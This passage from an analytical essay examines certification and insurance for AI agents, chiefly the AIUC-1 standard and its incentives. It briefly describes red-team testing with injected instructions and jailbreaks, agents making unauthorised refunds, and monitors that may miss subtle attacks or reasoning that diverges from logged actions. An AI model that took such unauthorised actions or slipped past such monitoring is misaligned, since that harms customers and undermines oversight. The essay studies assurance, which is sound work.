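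When AIUC launched in 2025, Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates financial incentives to reduce risk, because insurers track what goes wrong and can often require certain precautions. Marsh had made a similar argument for Cyber Catalyst. Unlike the Cyber Catalyst panel, AIUC published a standard that a product has to meet, so it issues certifications rather than designations.

### What the 51 requirements cover

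AIUC reproduced the 15 July 2026 release of AIUC-1 in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The release lists 51 active requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Filter inputs in real time |
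| Safety | 12 | Have outside experts test for harmful outputs every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop the agent from using its tools in unauthorised ways |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan for false statements by the agent that cost customers money |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks |

Accountability is the largest domain, and most of its requirements concern plans, records and named people. Only six of the 51 requirements call for tests by outsiders. These tests cover deliberate attacks, harmful outputs, off-topic outputs, risks defined by the customer, hallucinations (false statements that the agent presents as fact) and misuse of tools. The six are still important because they account for the thousands of simulated attacks that AIUC and its customers advertise.

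Two certified agents may have met different requirements, because AIUC decides which ones apply based on what the agent can do and where it runs. At least five requirements are optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review, monitoring the agent across its known risks, and giving users a way to pause or redirect it. A retailer that wants its staff to be able to stop an agent mid-conversation would need to ask whether the vendor chose that last requirement.

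Some of the wording is also lenient. A vendor must "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse, such as help with chemical or biological weapons. This seems to let a vendor that built its agent on another company's model describe that company's protections instead of adding its own. That is probably reasonable for a customer-service agent, since the model's developer is much better placed to prevent such misuse.

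### The evidence for a refund limit and a filter

In an AIUC example close to the retailer's problem, an agent attempts an unauthorised refund or uses the wrong payment tool. The relevant requirement, D003, is to restrict tool calls, the requests an agent sends to other software, when they are unsafe. The vendor shows the auditor the settings that control which tools the agent can use, the limits on how often it can use them or how much money it can move, and the log of its actions. Human approval for sensitive actions is an optional supplemental control.

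AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that auditors should rely on records of a model's actions, because its displayed reasoning may not match the steps it took. For example, if an agent's output gives a late parcel as the reason for a refund, auditors can check the log to see whether the agent looked up the parcel.

A second requirement, D004, is that outside experts test the agent at least every three months by trying to get it to take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data or make decisions beyond its role. In AIUC's example, the report lists the pass criteria, the weaknesses found, the repairs, the retest and the remaining risk. The company that uses the agent decides whether that risk is acceptable.

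A limit on refunds is especially useful to an insurer. If the agent can issue at most 20 refunds a day of up to $100 each, an attacker who defeats every other protection can take no more than $2,000 a day. The insurer can calculate that figure without knowing how good attackers will be next year. But the requirement does not specify how low the limit must be. A vendor could present a limit of 20,000 refunds a day, and the auditor would have to judge whether that was low enough.

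The standard is vaguer about filters. Requirement B005 is to filter inputs in real time with automated moderation tools. The vendor should connect such a tool, decide what it blocks and set its thresholds. Checking the filter's accuracy, delay and false alarms is optional, and the standard sets no minimum share of attacks that the filter must stop. PIGuard and Lakera Guard would both seem to meet the requirement, despite their very different rates of false alarms.

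AIUC-1 does test the filter indirectly. Under requirement B001, testers attack the whole agent at least quarterly with injected instructions, jailbreaks and simulated misuse of its tools. The vendor should then assign someone to fix each weakness by a deadline that depends on its severity. These tests may be more useful to the retailer than a laboratory score for the filter alone, because they can include attacks through an attachment that the filter never sees. But if an attack fails, the retailer can't tell whether the filter stopped it or the model would have refused anyway. If the protection came from the model, changing the model could remove it even if the filter stayed the same.

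### From application to certificate

*AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by the certified vendor Fin, divides the process into scoping, evidence collection, technical testing and a final audit report, and estimates that it takes four to ten weeks. Common Criteria certification takes much longer.

An outside auditor and AIUC divide the work. Schellman (2026), a US audit firm, became the first authorised auditor in February 2026. It collects evidence and writes a detailed report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. The accounting firm Sensiba says an auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British standards body BSI describes its part as an audit of operational controls, which also covers governance, policies and processes. The auditor can therefore confirm independently that the refund limit exists,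 but the retailer has to rely mostly on AIUC to know whether the agent resists attack.

Zeltser points out that AIUC also accredits the auditors. Sensiba and the security company Coalfire (2026) have provisional accreditation. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and promotes the insurance, and this combination of roles has drawn criticism.

Thousands of tests would be too many for people to run by hand. TecnoAndroid reports that AI runs them and analyses the results, and that people make the final check. In a hypothetical case where the software misjudged 1% of 5,000 results, reviewers would have 50 wrong verdicts to find.

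The number of tests also varies a lot. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, reported 5,835 for its agents, while KPMG's aIQ Capture platform underwent just over 900, according to CFO Dive. KPMG's certificate is not necessarily weaker, because an agent that does fewer things may need fewer tests, but it shows that not every certified agent goes through the "5,000 simulations" a buyer may have read about. KPMG said the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities, which does not rule out minor ones.

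A certificate lasts 12 months, and stays valid only if the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. The auditor's part of the assessment is annual. AIUC updates the standard every quarter. In early 2026, for instance, it merged the requirement to document approval of system changes into a broader one on accountability. Frequent updates let AIUC cover new attacks quickly, but certificates issued in January and October may be based on different requirements, so buyers should check the release of the standard as well as the certificate's date.

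Between tests, the vendor mostly checks itself. If it replaces the model inside the retailer's agent the day after a quarterly test, the next outside test could be almost three months away. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to decide in advance which changes need formal approval, and the standard's list includes choosing a model. The vendor must also test the changed system internally and record who approved it. In advice to the Financial Stability Board that was meant for banks, AIUC recommended a targeted reassessment after a new model, prompt or tool is introduced. AIUC-1 itself sets a minimum testing frequency but does not require an outside test after each such change.

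In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body of US accountants, which has a much wider reach. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The review combines AIUC-1 with the AICPA's own SOC 2, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The retailer could use it to examine its vendor and its agent together. However, the combined review might also share SOC 2's problems, including the "fast and easy" audits that worried Zeltser.

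### The policy for ElevenLabs' voice agents

On 11 February 2026, AIUC announced that ElevenLabs was the first company to go live with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1, an example of how the certificate and the insurance are meant to work together. Other companies use the ElevenLabs platform to build voice agents for customer support, sales and scheduling, and it has powered more than three million agents.

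ElevenLabs' AI agents were certified before they were insured. The company reported that they underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. AIUC based the test scenarios on documented failures of real AI systems, including hallucinations and prompt injection. AIUC explains in *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) that such tests give insurers the "empirical risk profile" they need. Insurers offered a policy that can cover the actions of voice agents deployed by ElevenLabs' customers. AIUC's example of an insurable loss is an agent giving a customer incorrect information.

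The policy's insurer, limit, price and exclusions do not appear to be public. AIUC refers only to "leading insurers". PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* says that the insurance runs through Lloyd's of London, but that would not identify the insurer, because Lloyd's is a market of many insurers. AIUC says that the tests "proved the robustness" of the product, but the number of simulated attacks that succeeded also seems to be private.

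These details determine what a policy is worth, and policies that differ in them could all be accurately advertised as insurance for the actions of AI agents. Suppose a retailer's voice agent misstates the returns policy to 2,000 customers, and honouring its promises costs $150 per customer, or $300,000 in total. An insurance policy with a $1 million limit and no deductible would pay all of it. With a $250,000 deductible, the policy would pay only $50,000. A policy that excluded promises the agent had no authority to make might pay nothing.

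The retailer would also need to know who can claim on the policy. ElevenLabs secured it, according to the announcement, but the policy covers agents that belong to ElevenLabs' customers. The retailer can claim directly if it is insured under the policy, but if only ElevenLabs is insured, the retailer may first have to show that ElevenLabs owes it money.

AIUC said that ElevenLabs' agents could now be insured "just like any other employee". The comparison is loose because a fault in a shared voice platform could affect thousands of companies at once, while an employee who misremembers the returns policy misleads only the customers they speak to. For the insurer, covering these agents may be closer to covering the 1,000 retailers that all installed the same filter.

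The platform's three million agents cannot all have the same instructions, data and tools, so 5,835 tests of the platform do not necessarily show how risky each agent is. A voice agent that can issue refunds poses different risks from one that only books appointments. AIUC seems to agree. Five months after the announcement, it told the Financial Stability Board that provider-level certifications "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. A retailer that connects a refund tool to its voice agent should find out whether the tests included agents with such a tool and whether the insurance policy covers them.

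ElevenLabs also helped write the standard, and its *What is AIUC-1?* describes the company as a technical contributor on the voice-specific requirements. Few others know as much about how voice agents fail, so its help probably improved the standard. But a buyer would be more reassured if people with no voice product to sell had also contributed to those requirements.

### Armilla and aiSure

Other insurers assess an AI system to decide whether to cover it, but do not issue a public certificate. Munich Re has offered such cover under the name aiSure since 2018. Typically, an AI vendor promises its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re examines the model and its test results before insuring the promise. If the model later falls below the agreed level, Munich Re pays. Payment depends on the model's measured performance, so nobody has to prove that the vendor was careless.

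Armilla, a Canadian company that evaluates AI systems, launched a liability policy with insurers at Lloyd's in 2025. It covers companies against claims from customers and others harmed by an AI tool that underperforms. Armilla first assesses the tool to give the insurers a baseline. At the launch, Armilla's chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%.

A trigger of this kind excludes expected errors. If the retailer's agent handles 100,000 conversations a year and gets 95% of them right, it makes 5,000 mistakes, and a policy that pays only for deterioration would cover none of them as long as accuracy stays at 95%. If accuracy fell to 85%, the agent would make 15,000 mistakes, and the retailer and its insurer might have to work out which 10,000 were due to the decline. ElevenLabs' policy may work differently, since AIUC's example is simply an agent that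 gives incorrect information, but the policy's trigger does not seem to be public either.

Insurance for a promised level of performance would suit a safety tool well in principle, but the performance would be hard to measure. The vendor of the retailer's filter could promise to stop 90% of injected instructions and insure that promise. A bank eventually learns about most of the fraud its detector missed, because customers complain about payments they did not make, but a retailer may never learn that an injected instruction got through, particularly if the attacker only copied some addresses. The vendor and the insurer would probably have to agree on regular tests with new attacks, and any insurance payment would then depend on who wrote the attacks.

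### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies instead

A vendor may also show the retailer a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes the two-stage certification process in its guide *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The auditor first reviews the management system's documents and design, then examines how well the organisation runs the system in practice, including how it manages AI risks. The certificate is valid for three years, with annual checks.

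Neither stage requires the auditor to attack the agent. Two vendors that assign responsibilities, review risks and keep good records could both get the certificate, even if one vendor's agent refuses nearly all fraudulent refund requests and the other's refuses only half. The second vendor should eventually find the problem in its risk review, and an auditor might object if it repeatedly failed to.

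Auditors have better oversight under ISO/IEC 42001 than under AIUC-1. ANAB, a US accreditation body that did not write ISO/IEC 42001, accredits Schellman to certify companies under it. Schellman's accreditation for AIUC-1 comes from the company that wrote that standard and issues its certificates. A buyer therefore has better grounds to trust an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor's competence, but learns less about the agent from that auditor.

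The two certificates can complement each other. A quarterly test can detect that an update has made an agent easier to trick, but a well-managed vendor may catch the problem before releasing the update. Schellman says leading AI companies are adopting both standards, though it sells audits for both. Fieldguide, which makes AI software for auditors, has both certificates and a SOC 2 report. For the retailer's decision about refunds, AIUC-1 is the most relevant of the three because it is the only one that involves attacking the agent.

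### Who certifies filters, monitors and red-teaming services?

The schemes described so far mostly cover agents and the companies that make them. Safety tools appear in AIUC-1 mainly as parts of an agent. AIUC says the standard applies to "identified agentic systems", and a filter that only labels messages as safe or harmful takes no actions of its own. Its vendor could truthfully advertise that certified agents use the filter, even if no one had certified the filter itself.

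To monitor an agent, vendors should log its tool calls and set up alerts for attempts to reach systems it has no permission to use. An auditor can check that the alerts exist and look at past ones, but this doesn't show whether the monitor would notice a subtle attack. A short log of alerts could mean that the agent behaved well or that the monitor missed what it did.

AIUC-1 is more useful for red-teaming services, which attack an AI system to find its weak points. Several of its testing requirements call for qualified outside assessors, and the vendor should keep records of their qualifications and independence. This vets the testers but doesn't measure how many weaknesses they typically miss, which someone could estimate by planting known flaws in an agent and counting how many the testers find.

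Fieldguide's software is probably the closest thing to a certified safety tool among AIUC's customers. In May 2026, Fieldguide (2026) announced that its AI agents, which help auditors, had received AIUC-1 certification after an audit by Schellman. Its platform also supports AIUC-1 audits, so an auditor could use certified software to help certify someone else's agent. But the certificate covers how safely Fieldguide's agents behave, for example whether an attacker can make them leak a client's data. An agent could pass those tests and still overlook a missing refund limit in the evidence it was reviewing.

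In the same announcement, AIUC's co-founder Dattani said that auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". In July, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety. The July statement is the better guide to what a certificate means. Vendors of Cyber Catalyst products had exaggerated similarly, but Marsh contradicted them in its own disclaimer.

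Independent tests such as BELLS-O give buyers more evidence about the filters themselves, but BELLS-O's results are not a certification. Vendors don't have to fix anything, there is no certificate to lapse when a product changes, and no insurer has agreed to act on the scores. In December 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons released another public benchmark, AILuminate, which grades how often chat models give unsafe answers in 12 hazard categories. A good filter might improve a model's grade, but the grade would measure the model and filter together.

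None of these arrangements has insurers evaluate AI filters, as Marsh's panel did with security software. AIUC-1 involves insurers and tests but covers agents, while BELLS-O tests filters without insurers. An organisation could combine the two by testing filters as Waibl and colleagues did, then asking insurers to record which filter each policyholder uses and to compare claims later.

AIUC has warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". If every insurer tested filters against the same set of attacks, the filters they approved would probably have the same weaknesses.

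| Scheme | Object assessed | Assessor | Who pays | Re-review | Insurance attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | An accredited auditor for the controls, AIUC for the attacks | The agent's vendor | Tests at least every three months, full reassessment every year | Available to some certified vendors; terms of the ElevenLabs policy apparently not public |
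| Armilla with Lloyd's insurers | An AI tool's performance before cover begins | Armilla | The company that buys the cover | Normally when the policy comes up for renewal | Liability cover for harm from a tool that underperforms |
| aiSure | A model's ability to meet a promised level | Munich Re | Usually the AI vendor, through the premium | Measurement against the promised level during the policy | Payment if performance falls below that level |
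| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | An accredited certification body | The organisation | Annual checks, new certificate after three years | None |
| BELLS-O | Filters and detectors | Waibl and colleagues | The research project; vendors do not apply | No fixed schedule | None |

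## Does a certifier gain more from rigour or from approval?

Vendors pay for most certificates for AI agents, and a vendor that is refused one gets little for its money. A certifier that depends on these fees therefore has a reason to approve. Insurers ought to be stricter, because they pay when an approved product fails. How much stricter depends on how much of the loss they bear and what else they earn from a certificate.

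### The case for insurers as private regulators

Economists have long worried that insurance makes people careless, an effect known as moral hazard. For example, a retailer whose insurer pays for every fraudulent refund has less reason to watch its agent. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can reduce this problem and sometimes regulate safety better than governments do.

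The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* argues that insurers want accurate information about risk because they pay for losses. They can use it to charge careful customers less, and customers then take the precautions that cost less than the discount. A government agency can collect the same information but does not lose money if it gets the risk wrong, whereas an insurer that keeps setting the wrong premiums loses profit and may go out of business.

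Insurers can also pay for precautions that help people other than the buyer. Ben-Shahar and Logue's example is LoJack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. It deters car theft in general, so part of the benefit goes to owners who never bought one, and too few people buy it. An insurer that covers many of the cars gets much more of the benefit than any single owner does, and insurers often gave 20% discounts to customers who installed it. Similarly, a retailer that reports a new way of tricking refund agents helps every other retailer, and an insurer that covers 1,000 of them could afford to pay for such reports.

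Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) apply the argument to AI in *AI Governance through Markets*. They expect insurance to make "safety-washing", or advertising safety that isn't there, less attractive. Their evidence that customers respond to prices comes from commercial property insurance. When premiums rose in disaster-prone areas, some owners installed new roofs to get better rates. But some also accepted higher deductibles, which lower the premium without making the building safer.

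### Do insurers want accurate tests?

An insurer wants accurate information only if it is worth the cost, and it often has a cheaper option than testing. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe insurers that accept most answers on an application form and investigate only the customers who later make a claim. If the answers were false, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. An insurer with 1,000 retailers as customers and 20 claims a year would have to investigate only 20 of them. This encourages honest applications, but it can't replace certification, because the insurer investigates only after a loss and nobody checks the other 980 retailers.

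Insurers also care about the losses they cover, which may differ from the harm a product does. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that insuring drivers only for their own injuries encourages them to buy heavy vehicles, which protect the driver but do more damage to others. An insurer that covers only the retailer's losses from stolen refunds would have little reason to test whether the agent leaks customers' addresses.

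An insurer can sometimes reduce claims without reducing harm. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes cases in which cyber insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that had been attacked. The aim was to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This made the company harder to sue, but it also meant the company learned less about how the attackers got in. Trout works for AIUC and favours insurance as a way to govern AI, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

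Critics such as Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whose work Trout discusses, doubt that insurers usually make the world safer than it would be without insurance. Suppose 1,000 uninsured retailers would suffer 20 frauds a year, insurance makes them careless enough to suffer 30, and the insurer's inspections reduce that to 24. The insurer can truthfully claim to have prevented six frauds, but there are still four more than there would be without insurance.

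Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, replies that the result depends on how careful companies were to begin with. If they had too little reason to take care, an insurer can improve matters despite moral hazard. He sees the most potential for insurers to help with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the company's customers. He finds much less potential for "product accidents and small risks", because customers already punish companies that sell bad products.

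AIUC's ElevenLabs policy can cover losses such as those from a voice agent misstating a returns policy. Such a loss looks much more like a product accident than a catastrophe, so on Trout's analysis insurers would have less to add there. However, customers can punish a bad product only if they can recognise it, and buyers of AI agents often can't, so an insurer that tests agents well could still help them.

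### Can insurers price safety, and do customers respond?

Schwarcz has since taken the criticism further in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), written with cybersecurity policy researcher Josephine Wolff. They recall that the US Department of Homeland Security convened experts in 2012 to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped insurers would learn which protections worked and offer discounts for them. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers instead based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. The insurers relied on questionnaires, which might show that a company encrypts its data but not how well. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 then took insurers by surprise.

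If careful and careless companies pay the same premium, neither has a financial reason to improve. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat this pattern, partly because testing an AI system properly requires money and expertise. In a fast-growing market, an insurer that skips the tests can offer lower prices and win customers before losses occur.

At-Bay is a partial exception, since it adjusted its prices according to which e-mail products its customers used. Trout adds that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have largely agreed to require certain controls. He also argues that crude prices have some value. If a premium rises with the number of conversations an agent handles, the retailer pays more as it exposes more people to mistakes. That might persuade the retailer to use the agent less, but Trout acknowledges that it would not reward the retailer for making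 the agent safer.

Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a new risk comes from nuclear power. By the 1970s, with very little data, insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report estimated one per 20,000. The insurers' estimate turned out to be much closer. They knew they were covering a potentially enormous loss, which gave them a strong reason to study the risk. An insurer with a $50,000 exposure to a refund agent has much less reason to do so.

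Even an accurately priced discount may be too small to change what a customer does. Each of the 1,000 retailers described earlier has an expected loss of $4,000 a year, and a filter that halves it saves the insurer $2,000, so the insurer can't offer a larger discount without losing money on it. If the filter costs $10,000 a year, no retailer will buy it for the discount alone. The insurer could refuse to cover retailers without a filter, but some of them would go to a competitor or do without insurance.

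Vendors of AI agents often have a stronger reason to get certified than a lower insurance premium. Rune Kvist of AIUC said in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that start-ups will pay to certify an agent for a particular customer because it will "unlock a contract". Such a vendor needs a certificate that its customer will accept, and has no reason to pay for a strict one if the customer can't tell it from a lenient one.

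### When approving an unsafe agent pays

In a simplified example with invented figures, a vendor offers a certifier $50,000 to certify an agent, and the certifier discovers that the agent is unsafe. Passing the agent adds a 5% chance of a $2 million claim, an expected cost of $100,000. If the certifier refuses, it loses the fee.

A certifier that also insures the agent and keeps the whole risk should refuse, because it would lose $50,000 on average by approving. If it has instead passed 90% of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, it bears only $10,000 of the expected cost and gains $40,000 on average by approving.

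| Share of the risk the certifier keeps | Expected cost to the certifier | Average gain or loss from approving |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100,000 | $50,000 loss |
| 50% | $50,000 | None |
| 10% | $10,000 | $40,000 gain |
| 0%, as for a laboratory that sells no insurance | $0 | $50,000 gain |

The reinsurer could prevent this if it knew what the certifier knew. It would charge about $90,000 more to take on 90% of the extra risk, and the certifier would again lose $50,000 by approving. But the reinsurer may have to charge the same rate for every certified agent, because it relies on the certifier to identify the unsafe ones.

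Reputation can change the answer. Suppose a claim caused by a careless test would cost the certifier $3 million in future business. A 5% chance of that is an expected loss of $150,000, so even the certifier that keeps only 10% of the risk would lose $110,000 by approving. But this assumes everyone finds out why the agent failed. If outsiders trace only one failure in ten to the test, the expected reputational loss falls to $15,000, and the certifier gains $25,000 by approving.

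Repeat business usually favours approval. Suppose two other vendors, both with safe agents, hear about the refusal and take their $50,000 fees to a more lenient certifier. Refusing then costs another $100,000, and even the certifier that keeps the whole risk is $50,000 better off approving. A certifier can remove part of the temptation to approve by charging for the assessment whatever the result, but it could still lose the vendor's business next year.

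### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on the effects of changing these incentives comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator at 473 of these plants.

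About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, or fine particles in the air. The back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which would be unlikely if the auditors were reporting honestly. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement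 did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions. This is stronger evidence than the comparisons of e-mail filters, because random assignment rules out cleaner plants having chosen stricter auditors. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so it is hard to know how much assigning auditors at random would achieve without, say, the back-checks.

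The two main AI certification schemes have few of these features.

| Feature of the Gujarat reform | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the client chooses the assessor | No for the auditor; AIUC always runs the attacks | No |
| A central fund pays the assessor | No, the vendor pays | No, the organisation pays |
| A second team repeats a random sample of measurements | No public sign of this | Accreditation bodies oversee certifiers but do not attack agents |
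| The assessor earns more for accuracy | Partly, through AIUC's income from insurance | No |

Back-checks would be harder for AI agents than for chimneys, but still feasible. The second team would need the same version of the agent, with the same tools and instructions. An agent can also respond differently to the same message, so a small discrepancy between the two teams' results would prove little. If AIUC reported that 2% of attacks succeeded, another laboratory running 500 attacks of the same kind should see about 10 succeed. If 50 did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

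Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants with high readings, which probably explains why the worst polluters reduced their emissions most. AIUC-1 has no comparable regulator. If an honest test found an agent unsafe, only the vendor's customers and insurers could pressure the vendor, and they would first have to see the result.

### AIUC's conflict and its defence

AIUC's roles range from writing the standard to selling the insurance. Zeltser considers this combination the most consequential question about the scheme's structure, and reports the security researcher Zack Korman's argument that it creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC might lose applicants if a requirement is demanding, or a renewal if a test is severe. If it refuses a certificate, it could lose both the fee and the sale of an insurance policy.

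Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to judge how likely they are to repay, and this contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, who briefly worked in financial services, told Kvist and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani that an issuer that disliked its rating could threaten to go to a competing agency. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The comparison is hard for AIUC to avoid, since TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes AIUC-1 as modelled partly on Moody's ratings.

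Kvist replied that Moody's had no financial stake in its ratings beyond its reputation, while AIUC's insurance business gives it "skin in the game". Dattani explained how this would work. AIUC planned to become a managing general agent, a company that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. Established insurers would pay the claims, and AIUC's income from them would depend on the profit they made on its policies. If losses were large, AIUC would earn much less or nothing. Kvist added that insurers would then refuse to work with AIUC and it would go out of business. (Labenz invested in AIUC's first funding round, which he disclosed.)

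This is a real difference from Moody's, but AIUC would still lose much less than the insurer. Suppose the insurer would make a $1 million profit without the unsafe agent, and AIUC receives 20% of it, or $200,000. A $2 million claim would wipe out the profit, so AIUC would lose its $200,000 but no more. At a 5% chance of such a claim, AIUC's expected loss is $10,000, the same as for the certifier with 90% reinsurance in the earlier example. AIUC's real share does not appear to be public, so its expected loss could be higher or lower.

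Insurance also increases what AIUC earns from approving an agent. According to *AIUC-1 Explained*, published by the AI security company Mindgard, AIUC receives both ordinary commission and commission that depends on results. If an agent's policy costs $100,000 a year and AIUC keeps 15% as ordinary commission (again, invented figures), a certificate that leads to a policy brings in $15,000 on top of the certification fee, which would more than cover the $10,000 expected cost in the previous example.

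The threat of losing its insurers probably disciplines AIUC more than the commission does. AIUC is a young company that depends on a few insurers, and a run of bad claims could ruin it. But an agent with a 5% chance of a large claim each year has a 77% chance of going five years without one, so AIUC could collect fees for a long time before its insurers noticed a problem. The threat works better for frequent, moderate losses, which would show up within a year or two.

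A more basic weakness is that a vendor can be certified without being insured. Dattani told Labenz that nearly every valuable use of AI needs outside testing, but not all need insurance. If an uninsured agent fails, AIUC's partner insurers have no claim to pay for that agent, and AIUC loses no commission. The founders' defence then depends on reputation, just as Kvist said Moody's did. A buyer persuaded by the insurance argument should check that the certified agent is insured.

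AIUC also helps some of its customers pass. Dattani described working with a company of two or three employees to add the required protections and fix the problems found in testing. This probably made the company's agent safer, but AIUC may later have to judge its own advice, and a failure would reflect badly on both AIUC and the customer. For the same reason, ISO/IEC's rules forbid bodies that certify management systems from offering consultancy on those systems.

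The founders' favourite precedent is UL. Kvist called its mark a broadly successful standard because insurers created it, knew what was going wrong and had a direct interest in fixing it. But insurance associations funded UL's testing, whereas vendors pay AIUC a yearly fee, which Kvist confirmed runs from five to six figures, and AIUC has to recruit the insurers. UL later came to depend on manufacturers' fees too, so its history does not show that vendors' money makes rigour impossible.

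Some things do push AIUC towards rigour. It consults a group of risk and security leaders from large companies, including JPMorgan Chase, and buyers of AI agents have good reason to want strict requirements. The founders may also care about more than profit. According to a note in Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Kvist is on the board of the Center for AI Safety and Dattani on that of METR, both non-profits concerned with AI risk. But investors or later managers may have different priorities.

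Even a sincere certifier has to decide when to stop testing. Kvist said there was no neat answer and that it depended on how much assurance people wanted and were willing to pay for. That is true of any testing business, but here the vendor pays for the extra tests while the retailer and its customers get much of the benefit, so AIUC may stop earlier than they would like.

### Changing who pays and who watches

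Brundage and colleagues propose several protections for audits of leading AI developers, and most could also apply to agents and safety tools. The easiest is disclosure of financial relationships. AIUC could usefully disclose its share of insurance profits, how many certified agents have policies, and how many applicants never pass. A buyer could then repeat the fee calculation with real numbers. But disclosure does not remove the temptation, and a retailer that needs a certified agent this month may have no better certifier available.

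They also want cooling-off periods before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit. This would stop an auditor from going easy on a future employer, but in such a small field it would also keep some of the few qualified people from doing work they could do well.

Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would go further. AIUC could easily do this with its few authorised auditors, but it would affect only the review of documents and controls. AIUC would still run every attack itself, so a serious reform would need a second organisation that can run the technical tests.

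Pooled funding would make a certifier less dependent on each vendor's fee. If 100 vendors each paid $50,000 a year into a fund, it would have $5 million a year for testing, and no vendor could withdraw its share because it disliked a result. But if an industry body run by the vendors controlled the fund, it could punish a strict laboratory by cutting the testing budget for everyone. Brundage and colleagues also mention payment by regulators, by insurers, or by the companies that use AI in high-stakes work. Those that use AI want accurate results, but each would prefer that another company paid for them.

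They consider payment by insurers or regulators especially promising, but they recommend no model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Payment by insurers would bring AI certification closer to UL's origins. The fee calculation suggests that this would work only if the insurer keeps a substantial part of the risk. An insurer that reinsures nearly all of it may prefer a cheap test that helps it sell policies.

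For catastrophic risks, Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that its policyholders own. If the leading AI developers insured one another, each would lose money when a careless member caused a disaster, so all would have a reason to want strict inspections. No single developer would control the board. The members might still agree to be lenient about a risk they all shared, particularly if reducing it would slow them all down.

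Certifiers face pressure over access as well as money. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators who test unreleased AI models depend on developers for access to the next one, and may soften their findings to keep it. Even a laboratory with generous public funding would face this problem if developers could refuse it access, so any reform of payment would also have to guarantee access.

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit whose standards would need government approval. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Such a body would fill a gap in AIUC-1, because no outside body approves AIUC, which approves the auditors. Since an auditor can keep excellent records of a weak test, the overseer would need to repeat some of the test attacks as well as read the auditor's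 files.

The paper's co-authors include people from AIUC, UL Solutions, METR and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. All four organisations might sell or carry out such assessments. According to the paper, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Still, its call for more auditing, which would bring these organisations work, deserves more scepticism than its proposals for overseeing auditors, which would make their work harder.

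The insurers behind AIUC's policies could introduce one of the Gujarat reforms without waiting for a regulator. They already bear the losses, so they could pay another laboratory to repeat a random 500 of every 5,000 tests on the same version of the agent, and reduce AIUC's commission if the results differed too much. AIUC would then have a reason to test accurately long before the first large claim.

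## Can a certifier get enough data to judge an AI system?

A second laboratory could repeat AIUC's tests to check whether AIUC ran them honestly. But even honest tests may provide too little information to judge an agent, and so may an insurer's claims records or a developer's files.

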